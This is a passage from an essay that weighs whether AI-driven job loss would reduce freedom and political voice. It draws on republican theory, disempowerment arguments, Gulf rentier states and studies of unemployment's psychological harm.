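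Widerquist imagines a labour market with many openings, all offering long hours and low pay. A boss who bullied his staff would lose them to other firms, so no particular boss has much power over anyone. On Pettit's account, perhaps nobody dominates these workers. Widerquist says they are still unfree, because they must take one of these jobs or risk homelessness.

Pettit best explains the danger of a payer with too much discretion, and Widerquist best explains the danger of having no alternative.

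### The agency view for individuals

Applied to one person at a time, the agency view amounts to this argument:

1. A wage that a worker could earn from any of many employers gives her some independence.
2. An income from a single payer who can stop it at will does not.
3. Depending on such a payer is bad even if the payer is generous.
4. So people who go on receiving their full former pay can still end up less free.

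#### Does a wage make people independent?

Jubb (2008) argues in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power* that people are free in markets, in the republican sense, if they have either a right to exit or effective market power. For example, a translator with three publishers bidding for her work has market power, so she can stop working for a rude editor.

Widerquist replies that a choice of masters does not make anyone free. He describes two islands, one where Mary Ann is a slave and another where Gilligan has all the legal rights of a free man, but Mr Howell owns everything except a hole in the ground, where Gilligan must stay if he refuses to work. Their lives are identical. If ten of Mr Howell's children inherit the island and offer the same terms, Gilligan can choose which of them to serve, but he is no better off. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* quotes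 the writer Ivor Southwood, who compares a worker in this position to "a prisoner whose jailer tosses him a bunch of keys to identical cells".

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks wage earners are fully independent, but the argument is only that they have some independence. Widerquist's own low-paid workers can leave a boss who bullies them, though they then have to work for another. Some workers also have more protection than others. Arnold notes that Google's software engineers are in a much better position to bargain with the company than its janitors are.

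Even before AI removes many jobs, it may weaken the protection workers get from being able to leave an employer. Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argues that this ability means little if the next employer treats people the same way. She describes a CV-screening tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and job applicants with non-Western names who change them to get past screening software. If most employers used similar systems, an applicant rejected by one could be rejected by the rest.

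#### Does one payer mean dependence?

A payer's discretion matters more to a person's dependence than whether there is only one payer. An insurer contracted to pay an annuity for life has little power over the customer, even if it is the only payer, because a court would make it pay. State payments vary in how much discretion they allow. A caseworker who decides each month whether a claimant has tried hard enough to find work has a lot. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) notes that the threat from such bureaucracies has led some republicans to favour a basic income. Pettit (2007), in *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?*, adds that if everyone had a right to the payment, people who relied on it would not be a separate class of claimants dependent on the goodwill of others.

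But parliament could still cut a universal payment. For Pettit, the law does not dominate citizens if they control it on equal terms, so whether this power would dominate recipients depends on whether people without jobs would keep their political influence. Widerquist trusts majorities less. He wants nobody to be at the mercy of "an individual, a class, a system, or a state", including a democratic state.

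Automation would also make the same benefit rules more oppressive. Today a claimant can, at least in principle, escape an overbearing benefits office by finding a job. If AI made her labour worthless, she could no longer do this, and officials would have more power over her. This seems to me the best reason to accept that a replacement income could leave people more dependent than a wage did.

#### Is dependence on a generous payer bad?

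Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, thought that a man who serves the kindest master is as much a slave as one who serves the worst. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* makes the same point about a wife with no money of her own, who depends on her husband's goodwill even if he always gives her the housekeeping money. People who depend on someone's goodwill in this way have good reason to be careful about what they say.

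A sceptic can answer that a recipient loses very little if the payer would never stop the money. I think this is a fair answer to the claim that unused power is a grave harm in itself, but nobody can be sure what a payer will do over a recipient's lifetime. If there is a 2% chance each year that parliament will cut the translator's payment, and she lives another forty years, the chance of at least one cut is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

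Her old job was probably less secure than the payment. But if she lost the job she could look for another, whereas if parliament cuts the payment she has nowhere else to apply. So the argument works even for someone who cares only about actual interference, as long as the payment is easy to cut and the recipient has no other way to earn.

### Work as a place of domination

Critics of paid work can fully accept the agency view of dependence and still deny that job loss would make people less free, because many workers already live under somebody else's power. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "private government", in which employers govern workers who usually have no say in the rules. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* quotes her as saying that most American workers do not realise how far this power reaches outside working hours. Most believe that a boss can't fire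 them for a Facebook post or for supporting the wrong candidate, but only about half have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty.

Arnold argues that employers dominate workers mainly because competition forces firms to hold down wages and make people work harder. Even a kind employer has to use his power against his workers' interests or risk going out of business. Competition doesn't require other abuses, such as sexual harassment or pressure to attend a political rally. Arnold thinks employers would dominate workers even if everyone had an unconditional income. *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control* contrasts this kind of position with that of Pettit and Frank Lovett, who think existing regulation, a free market and a basic income that lets people quit would be enough to prevent domination.

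Pettit and Lovett seem to me closer to the truth about someone who can leave without much loss, such as a volunteer who can go home if the organiser is a tyrant. But people can lose a great deal other than money by leaving, as would a scientist who can do her research in only one laboratory, and in such cases Arnold has a point.

The political theorist Kathi Weeks goes further than either side. In *The Problem with Work* (2011), she objects to the central place of work in people's lives as well as to how employers treat workers, and she calls for shorter hours and a basic income so that people can refuse some work. Nineteenth-century American labour republicans also wanted shorter hours, partly to give workers time to develop their minds. On this view, the end of paid work could be liberating.

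I think people could gain control over their lives by losing wage work, but only if the income that replaces wages comes on better terms than the wages did. Someone who escapes a domineering manager and then has to please a domineering official has not gained much. Weeks wants people to have the power to refuse work, but AI could take their work away without giving them that power.

### Why alternatives may not be enough

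Alexander Bryan argues in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (2022) that people with a secure income who could turn down any job might still be under the power of those who own most of the economy. He builds on the political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who holds that owners as a class dominate workers because owners knowingly defend the property laws that leave workers with no reasonable alternative to a job. Bryan thinks a free person needs such an alternative and must also be able to support herself by productive activity without depending on people she can't hold to account.

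He asks how far she relies on the cooperation or permission of others to meet her needs in this way, and whether she has enough control over them to make them take account of her interests. He calls reliance without this control dependence. Relying on a plumber is harmless if there are plenty of plumbers and the law protects customers. App developers are worse off, because Apple and Google decide which apps to promote and how much of the revenue to take. Cities can be in the same position. In 2017, 238 of them competed to host Amazon's second headquarters, and their offers included an exclusive airport lounge and renamed streets.

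The translator who owns assets might use some of them to start a small press. She would have no boss, but she would need online shops to list her books and, perhaps, a few AI companies to sell her the tools her competitors use. If these shops and AI companies could change their terms at any time, they would have some of the power her employer used to have.

Bryan's test is demanding, and few people alive today would pass it completely. He accepts that working on terms one can't control is a less serious loss than being forced to work. But if machines produced nearly everything more cheaply than people could, most people would fail the test, including those with generous incomes, because hardly anyone could support herself by her own efforts. Even someone who never wanted to produce anything has some reason to care about this, because the ability to earn would protect her if the payments stopped.

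### When losing a job would make someone freer

Widerquist describes Denis, a 43-year-old who has washed dishes in a restaurant for 24 years. He has a mild intellectual disability, not severe enough to qualify him for benefits, and he can't get better than minimum-wage work. Suppose a machine took over the dishes and Denis received the same money as a legal right, with no conditions. He would not have chosen to leave, and he might miss the kitchen. But his agency would rise, because he could refuse a bad job for the first time in his adult life.

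A freelance translator with twelve regular clients can lose any one of them without being ruined. If AI replaced her work and she lived on a payment that an official reviewed every month, she would have less agency even if the payment matched her old income, because all of it would depend on that official.

It is harder to say what would happen to her if the payment were secure. She would gain time and the power to refuse any job, but she could no longer raise her income by working more, or fall back on her skill if the law changed. Most of the workers in Jacobs's survey would have welcomed the exchange, but unlike her, they could still have taken another job afterwards.

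## Bargaining power: why workers nobody needs may lose their political voice

The translator's payment is secure only as long as enough people with influence support the law that guarantees it. Today a government that halved everyone's benefits would lose votes. It might also face a rail strike, tax officials who work slowly on purpose and police officers with angry relatives. According to the collective form of the agency view, people have much of their political voice because others need their labour. If AI did the work, they could lose that voice even if their incomes stayed the same.

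### A formula for political power

Fernando Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that people who expect AI to take jobs worry mainly about poverty and losing meaning in their lives, and that more of them should worry about disempowerment. He points out that even the most powerful person depends on other people, who can veto a political order by refusing to contribute to it. Lorry drivers can stop an economy, police officers can stand back while a protest topples the government, and soldiers can mutiny.

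He counts a group as empowered if it has a say in the political order of its state, and he sums up the conditions in a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

Borretti argues that a group has power if and only if its members can act together and can either use violence or withhold work that the state needs. His first version included only violence and coordination. That fits a warrior elite, but it cannot explain why voters in modern democracies have a say even though they rarely threaten anyone. He added work because, if everyone stopped doing their jobs, the army would run out of food and the police would go unpaid.

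| Group | Violence | Work to withhold | Coordination | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval peasants | Little | Yes, they grew the food | No, they were poor, illiterate and scattered | No |
| Soviet citizens | Little | Yes | No, the state watched and censored their communications | No |
| Employees in a democracy today | Little | Yes | Yes, most can read, live in cities and talk freely | Yes |
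| People whose labour AI has replaced | Little, if machines also do the fighting | No | Doubtful, if AI watches everyone | No |

Peasants could have starved their lords, but a village that stopped sowing would probably have faced soldiers before the next village heard about it. Employees today can act together. When Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023, they made generative AI a central issue instead of letting the studios' managers decide how to use it. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), their agreement protected writers' authorship and the work the union covers, but left open whether studios could train AI models on their scripts. The studios negotiated because they needed scripts and had no other good way to get them.

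A population whose labour nobody needs would be in a weaker position than the peasants, because it would have nothing to withhold. Borretti thinks this could happen even if everyone kept a job. The economist Alex Imas expects employment to move to the "relational sector", where customers pay partly for human contact, as they do with therapists, fitness instructors and live performers. Borretti replies that if all the world's podcasters went on strike, nothing would happen. His example is a little selective, since Imas's list also includes nurses and childcare workers, whose strikes can hurt a government badly. But those strikes hurt because patients and parents vote, or because the patients' employers need them back at work. If AI had also replaced the patients at work, a nurses' strike could hurt the government only through the patients' votes.

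### Other versions of the argument

Rudolf Laine made a similar case in a December 2024 essay on capital after human-level AI, published as L Rudolf L. He assumed that governments would pay everyone a basic income, so poverty was not his main worry. He argued that since the industrial revolution, governments that wanted a rich and powerful country have needed skilled workers and a prosperous middle class, which has given them selfish reasons to treat people well. AI that replaced labour would remove those reasons.

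Laine also worried that people who start with neither money nor power would lose the chance to change the world through talent. The Wright brothers had only the resources of a bicycle shop, but they beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. Money could not easily buy their talent. If anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best AI engineer, well-funded competitors like Langley would win. Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, whose citizens live very well but can't affect anything beyond their own social circle. This adds to Borretti's argument, because a person can lose the chance to rise even in a country where the public as a whole keeps its veto.

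*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a collection of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, has much less financial reason to invest in its people. Drago and Laine expect a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to behave the same way. Parents would still want human teachers, for example, but the government would gain no future taxpayers by paying for schools.

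They also suggest a warning sign that anyone could check, which is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI and the companies that use it. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from AI grew close to those oil shares, governments would have less reason to care whether their citizens could earn anything.

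*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it from them. People keep economies and governments working in their interest explicitly, through means such as voting and boycotts, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without them. The paper suggests that the implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear. For example, a government that depends on human soldiers can't treat the public it recruits from too badly, and any soldier can refuse an order to shoot. Automated weapons would remove both limits.

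Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that profits by replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to pass laws protecting workers. They call it relative disempowerment when people stay prosperous but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when people can't meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment matters more here because it could happen even if the state fully replaced people's lost wages.

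### Testing the shared argument

Despite their differences, these writers share roughly this argument:

1. Ordinary people have a political voice largely because governments and employers need their work, their taxes and their service as soldiers and officials.
2. AI could remove that need.
3. Rulers who did not need the public would sooner or later stop sharing power with it.
4. So ordinary people could lose their political voice even if they kept their incomes.

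#### Do people have a voice because others need them?

The history of voting rights gives this idea some support. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why rulers gave up power and finds that most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them. Industrialists' growing need for educated workers probably helped too. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) gives revolt a larger role, citing evidence that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution rose. The British prime minister Earl Grey reportedly said he wanted electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Whichever account is right,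 rulers shared power when they needed people or feared them, and AI could weaken both motives.

If political power came from work in farms, mines and factories, democracies should have become more authoritarian as people moved into offices and shops, but on the whole the opposite happened. Borretti answers that the material part of the economy stayed just as vital while it employed fewer people. About 80% of the French economy is services, yet strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyse the country. Office workers benefit from the power of lorry drivers and dockers without having to use it. Borretti himself does not much like this answer, because it is hard to disprove. It implies that democracies could look healthy until machines replaced the last vital workers.

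Pensioners are a more serious problem for his formula. They don't work and they rarely riot, but he calls their generation the most powerful group in every Western country. An article in The Political Quarterly argues that governments in ageing democracies keep inflation low to protect pensions and invest too little in the young, because older voters would punish them for doing otherwise. A reply in the same journal finds mixed evidence for this in Britain. But even if older voters have only ordinary influence, the "if and only if" in his formula is wrong.

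The best way to repair the argument is to say that a group without leverage can rely on people who have it. Pensioners' votes count because the people who could overturn an election, such as soldiers and officials, want elections to continue. They have parents, and they expect to be old one day. This saves most of the argument, since if AI replaced the soldiers and officials, pensioners and everyone else would have nobody left to rely on. But it also means that people can keep a political voice without leverage if those who have it support the rules. The outcome would then depend on what the people who controlled the AI systems wanted.

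#### Could AI remove the need for people?

Even the extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues' model does not come close to this. Borretti accepts that AI and human minds may always be good at different things, in which case people would keep some work that matters.

A small number of indispensable workers would protect everyone else only if they cared enough to turn down high pay from a government that wanted their loyalty. Suppose AI did everything except repair the electricity grid. The electricians could force almost any concession from the government, and they might use their power for everyone's benefit. But the government could also just pay them very well. Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers of oil states use their wealth to keep the loyalty of important groups such as the military.

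*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which examines the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, observes that a worker loses economic power once an employer can compare the cost of her work with that of an automated alternative, well before she appears in unemployment figures. The radiologist in Gans's model would find it harder to win a strike once the machine was on the market. If the Hollywood studios had been able to get good scripts from AI in 2023, the writers could have stayed on strike for a year without costing the studios much.

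#### Would rulers stop sharing power?

Borretti thinks that if his prediction fails, the most likely reason is inertia. Everyone with power may prefer a working system to chaos and keep it going even though it no longer depends on ordinary people.

*Crisis without Collapse* offers a model that explains how institutions can become so durable. An elite decides how much to redistribute, an amount written as θ. People compare the life they would have under θ, which we can call V(θ), with what they could expect from a revolt, R. The elite gives away just enough to make revolt not worth the trouble, so it chooses the θ* for which

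V(θ*) = R

Chances to revolt don't last, and people have little reason to trust a promise the elite makes only while it is frightened, so they demand things that are harder to take back, such as the vote or constitutional rights to support. Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s to win workers away from the socialist party, which he had banned. Social insurance outlasted both the ban and the German Empire.

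In the same model, if automated police made revolt hopeless, R would fall and the elite could reduce θ without danger. Institutions would have to survive without the threat that produced them, and they sometimes fail even when that threat exists. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study finding that only about a fifth of democracies recover once that process has begun. Many democracies are young, so older ones may do better. But Laine notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in a liberal democracy, and everyone else would have weaker institutions to rely on.

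Ownership might replace labour as a source of power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, objects that people would still own the machines even if nobody earned a wage, so income would go to human owners and governments could tax any AI systems that earned money. On this view, the realistic danger is that a few people would end up with nearly all the power. Humanity would lose control only if AI systems failed to do what their owners wanted. Because the change would be gradual, people would also have time to respond.

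This objection is strong against the idea that nobody would remain in charge, but much weaker against the agency view, because the translator loses her say whether a machine or a few dozen shareholders make the decisions. The objection would be stronger if everyone owned a share, since owners also have something that others need. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns that democracies could become unstable if workers own little capital, and cites Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund, as an example of how to avoid this. But a right to a share of the profits also depends on the law, so people with no other leverage would have to trust the government to respect it.

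People may also resist while they still have something to withhold. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke conflict before the technology arrives. His criticism seems right, and the screenwriters' strike is a small example of such resistance. But resistance might not succeed, since workers' leverage may shrink while they are still deciding whether to act.

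### The Gulf states

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the closest thing to a real test, because their governments have long supported citizens without needing much of their labour. In 2001, according to Chan and colleagues, the public sector employed more than 60% of working citizens in most of these countries, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. These jobs were secure and well paid, with light duties. Many young people chose to stay unemployed while they waited for one rather than work for a private firm.

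Citizens seem to have been content with this. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees do. But the finding covers Arab countries in general, and good pay for easy work could explain it even if the jobs gave people no sense of purpose.

Oil prices fell sharply in the summer of 2014, and Gulf governments began to withdraw some of the benefits. IISD's *Energy Pricing Reforms in the Gulf* describes price rises in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2015, followed by rises in Oman, Bahrain and Qatar over the next two years. By 2016 all six monarchies had raised transport fuel prices, and three had raised citizens' household electricity and water prices, according to *End of the 'big oil giveaway' is underway in the Persian Gulf* (2016). Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain also introduced a 5% sales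 tax.

Krane's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* points out that at least nine governments in the region cut energy subsidies, which many scholars had thought rulers could not do safely. In the standard theory of rentier states, citizens accept having little political voice in return for benefits, so a ruler who takes the benefits away should face trouble. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) reports that some of these energy prices had stayed fixed for more than fifty years.

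Accounts of the public's reaction differ. Chan and colleagues write that the cuts prompted pushback, which the authorities often met with repression and tighter limits on civic life. The Baker Institute, a research centre at Rice University, saw few signs of protest and suggested that the wars and upheaval after the Arab Spring had made people afraid of revolution. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), some observers also thought the Saudi government had benefited from the timing of sectarian tension, which drew attention away from its finances. These accounts are compatible, since some people may have protested while most kept quiet. In either case, citizens who had been comfortable and satisfied had little power to stop the government from changing the terms.

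This partly supports the agency view. But higher petrol prices and a 5% tax are much less serious than losing one's livelihood, and the Gulf rulers had been far more generous than they needed to be if they cared only about oil revenue.

Drago and Laine discuss one explanation, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most Gulf monarchs did. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money. Their explanation fits Borretti's formula, with violence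 taking the place of work. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

### Oil and democracy

Researchers disagree about whether oil itself keeps countries undemocratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared many countries and concluded that it does. But a country with oil may be undemocratic for an older reason. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone struck oil there. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) therefore followed individual countries over time to see whether they became less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals, and found no such effect.

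Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which gained control in the 1970s of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on whether a government can live on the money. For AI, the taxes a government collects from AI companies would then matter more than how rich the companies become.

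In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. *Crude Democracy*, a book based on statistics and case studies, argues that oil can promote democracy as well as dictatorship, through different mechanisms. Wealthy people often oppose democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them, and oil might weaken that opposition by paying for public services. AI could have a similar effect if it made a country so rich that looking after everyone cost the owners very little.

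Most of this research is about whether dictatorships become democratic. Less of it covers whether established democracies would survive a windfall, but that evidence is more encouraging. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its public fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. But about 70% of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government still needs Norwegians to work.

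AI may threaten people's political voice more than oil wealth does. Oil runs out or loses its value, which gives rulers a reason to prepare their citizens for other work, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. Rulers of oil states also need people to staff their ministries and armies. A government with sufficiently capable AI might need neither a trained workforce nor loyal soldiers. But the United States and much of Europe would start with courts, elections and a public used to having a say in government, while the Gulf monarchies were not democracies when the oil money arrived.

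## Why unemployment hurts: lost purpose tested against lost control

No country has yet stopped needing its people's labour, but millions of people have lost their jobs, and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about what hurts them most. Some blame the loss of the routine, company and purpose that a job provides. Others blame poverty and insecurity, which stop people from planning their lives. These explanations roughly match the meaning view and the agency view.

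### Marienthal and Jahoda's theory

Marienthal was an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the villagers and published their findings in 1933. The villagers now had whole days to themselves, which the researchers called a "tragic gift". *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) reports Jahoda's view that people who had lived by school and factory timetables since childhood could not organise their own time without them. They squandered their days, and their mental health suffered.

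In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), Jahoda turned this into a general theory. People take jobs for the money, but a job also gives them five latent benefits they may never have looked for. It structures their time, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared effort that is useful to others, gives them a recognised status, and makes them do something every day. Jahoda thought people need all five to stay mentally healthy. She also thought almost any job provides them, even one the worker dislikes, while hobbies and voluntary work rarely provide enough.

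Only part of Jahoda's theory supports the meaning view. On that view, the things people would lose include being useful to others and having a recognised status, but not time structure or regular activity, since a prisoner can have plenty of both. Jahoda could therefore be right that unemployed people miss their jobs for reasons other than money, even if the meaning view is wrong about which reason matters most.

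The Marienthal study could not settle the question because the villagers were also destitute. Some lacked necessities such as food and clothing, which would make most people miserable whether or not their days had structure. Jahoda believed that modern welfare states had largely eliminated this kind of poverty, so unemployed people now suffered mainly from losing the latent benefits of work.

### Fryer's theory

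The psychologist David Fryer objected that Jahoda treated people as passive, as if they would do nothing unless an employer made them. He argued that people naturally make plans and try to carry them out, and that unemployment hurts because it prevents this. Unemployed people are too poor to do much of what they want, and they do not know how long they will be out of work. A man who wants to train as an electrician may be unable to pay for the course, and may not know whether he will still live in the same town when it ends.

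Fryer's theory grew out of interviews with eleven unemployed people who were thriving, which he and Roy Payne published in 1984. They were an unusual group, with strong political, religious or personal values, and they filled their days with activities they had chosen. Fryer and Payne concluded that these people had lost their employment but still had work, in the broad sense of doing things for a purpose.

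Jahoda replied that all eleven had found the five benefits somewhere else. This may be true, but it makes her theory hard to disprove, because anyone who is happy without a job can be said to have found the benefits elsewhere. Fryer's theory was also hard to test, because he never defined agency precisely. Researchers comparing the theories usually measured lack of money, the subject Fryer had discussed most.

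### How much harm job loss does

Workplace closures provide the best evidence that losing a job does harm, because a closure dismisses everyone who works there. An employer who dismisses only a few people may choose those who are often ill, so their poor health may have come before the job loss.

Browning and Heinesen (2012), in *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization*, used Danish records from 1980 to 2006 to follow men with steady jobs whose plants had closed. Chan and colleagues report that these men were 79% more likely to die in the year of the closure than similar men who had kept their jobs, and 11% more likely to die over the following twenty years. The 11% covers the whole period, so the risk was not necessarily still 11% higher in the twentieth year.

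The percentage increases represent a small number of deaths. A 2011 working paper from the same project, which put the increases at 84% and 10%, compared 33,070 men from closed plants with a much larger control group. In the first year, about 36 in every 10,000 displaced men died, against about 20 in 10,000 of the others. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease more than doubled. Suicides roughly quadrupled, although this estimate rests on only 15 deaths among the displaced men. Deaths from cancer did not clearly rise. This pattern suggests that acute stress and despair caused many of the extra early deaths, but a man might despair because he felt useless or because he could not pay his mortgage.

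Studies elsewhere also find that job loss shortens lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that the death rate of long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50% to 100% in the year after they lost their jobs, and was still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier.

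A Finnish study suggests that the worker's own loss of purpose cannot fully explain why unemployment hurts. Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues (2020), in *In Sickness and in Health*, estimated that for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs there were 115 extra deaths over two decades, 40% of them among the men's partners. The partners, who had not lost the jobs themselves, may have suffered from the household's lower income, or from living with someone who was drinking more or had become depressed.

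Losing a job when many others do may reduce shame, but it did not protect the lives of the men in the Danish working paper. Where local unemployment was above 9%, displaced men were 58% more likely to die over the first four years, compared with 19% where it was lower. Perhaps men in high-unemployment areas found it harder to get another job, which would have prolonged every other loss.

#### How much money helps

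Displaced workers can lose a lot of income even in generous countries, so Denmark's strong welfare state doesn't show that the harm there had little to do with money. Comparisons between countries, and between richer and poorer workers, give a better idea of how much money matters.

*Job loss, wealth and depression during the great recession* compared workers aged 50 to 64 in the United States and 13 European countries, using interviews held every two years from 2006 to 2010. When workers lost their jobs because their firm closed unexpectedly, their scores for depressive symptoms rose by about 28% in the United States and 7.5% in Europe. Americans who had been poorer before the recession fared worse than richer ones, while wealth made no clear difference in Europe. In *Stronger welfare policies meant that older workers who lost their jobs...* (2014), the study's lead author, Carlos Riumallo-Herl,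 attributes the difference between the two regions to Europe's stronger welfare policies.

In a study described in the review *Wealth and depression*, Gallo and colleagues found that among people with less than the median amount of savings and other non-housing wealth, those who had lost a job were still more depressed four and six years later than those who had not. Among people with more than the median, there was no significant difference. But the evidence is mixed. Another study in the review found that wealth protected white workers but not African-American ones, and a third found no significant relation.

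If Gallo and colleagues are right, money prevents much of the lasting harm, but their result does not show how. Savings pay the bills, and they also let a person wait for a decent job or choose to retire early. Those are forms of control, so the result fits Fryer's account better than Jahoda's.

### Testing the two theories together

Studies of closures show that job loss does harm, but most don't measure purpose, routine or financial worry, so they cannot show which of these explains the harm. Other researchers have therefore asked people about all three at once.

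In an early direct comparison, published in 2001, Creed and Macintyre gave 248 unemployed Australians questionnaires about their well-being, their financial strain and their access to each of Jahoda's five benefits. Financial strain was the best predictor of well-being. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, in that order, but social contact and regular activity did not. Fryer was therefore right about the largest factor, though it was not the only one, as Jahoda had argued.

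Later researchers tried to work out how much of the gap between employed and unemployed people each benefit explains. They used a method called mediation analysis, which is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that employed people score 70 on a well-being scale and unemployed people score 60. Unemployed people also score 4 points higher on financial strain, and each point of strain goes with 1.5 points less well-being. They score 3 points lower on sense of purpose, and each of those points goes with 1 point of well-being. The gap then breaks down like this:

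10 = (4 × 1.5) + (3 × 1) + 1

Financial strain accounts for 6 points, lost purpose for 3, and 1 point remains unexplained. Statisticians would say that financial strain and lost purpose partially mediate the effect of unemployment, or fully mediate it if the unexplained part were too small to distinguish from zero.

In this calculation, a benefit matters much only if unemployed people have less of it and having less of it goes with feeling worse. If they had far fewer business cards than other people but nobody cared about business cards, the difference would not explain why they feel worse.

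#### Paul and colleagues

In a meta-analysis, Paul and colleagues pooled the results of 106 studies published between 1980 and 2019 to get a more reliable estimate. They reported both figures the calculation needs but did not multiply them. The first column of numbers below shows how far employed people were ahead of unemployed people on each benefit, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. The second shows how strongly each benefit predicted mental health when the others were held constant. The last column shows the product of the two as a share of the total for all the benefits.

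| What a job provides | Employed people's lead | Weight in predicting mental health | Rough share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 | 31% |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 26% |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 19% |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 16% |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3% |

The shares are rough, because the two sets of numbers come from partly different studies and some are uncertain. The lead in status, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 1.42. But money clearly matters more than Jahoda expected, even in modern welfare states, though it explains less than half of the gap. Purpose and status together explain somewhat more than money does.

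Collective purpose was the best predictor of mental health when the researchers looked at each benefit separately, and money overtook it only when they considered all six together. It is hard to say exactly how much each benefit contributes because they overlap. People with well-paid jobs tend to have status too, and people who work with others towards a shared goal have company. All six together explained 19% of the differences in people's mental health, leaving most of them unexplained.

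#### Aitken and colleagues

*The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 sources covering 69,723 people in a full mediation analysis. It treated Fryer's theory as a claim about money and Jahoda's as a claim about the five latent benefits. Employed people had more of every benefit, and people with more of any benefit were less distressed and more satisfied with their lives.

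The results differed between distress and life satisfaction. Differences in money, time structure, social contact, collective purpose and status explained all of the extra distress among unemployed people. Regular activity was the only benefit of work that explained none of it.

Only money, collective purpose and status explained any of unemployment's effect on life satisfaction, and together they explained only part of it. A routine and some company may help unemployed people feel less anxious, but they don't seem to change how people judge their lives as a whole. That judgement seems to depend more on whether they are solvent, useful and respected, and it also depends on something else that Aitken and colleagues did not measure.

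Loss of control might account for some of the unexplained part, but there are other possible explanations. People may be disappointed that their planned career is over, or they may rate their lives lower because they believe a good life includes a job.

#### A large German survey

Bähr and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, using a 2020 survey of 9,303 people in Germany. On a scale from 0 to 10, unemployed people rated their satisfaction with their health about 1.1 points lower than full-time workers did. Money and the latent benefits explained about 75% of this difference, 68% of the difference in mental health and 85% of the difference in general health.

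Financial strain again had the strongest effect. Status, which mattered so much in the meta-analyses, had no significant link with satisfaction with health. Once the researchers had adjusted for pay and occupation, people who worked few hours reported about as much purpose, social contact and status as people who worked many. This suggests that a job with short hours can provide most of what a job with long hours does, apart from money.

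### Whether these tests measure control

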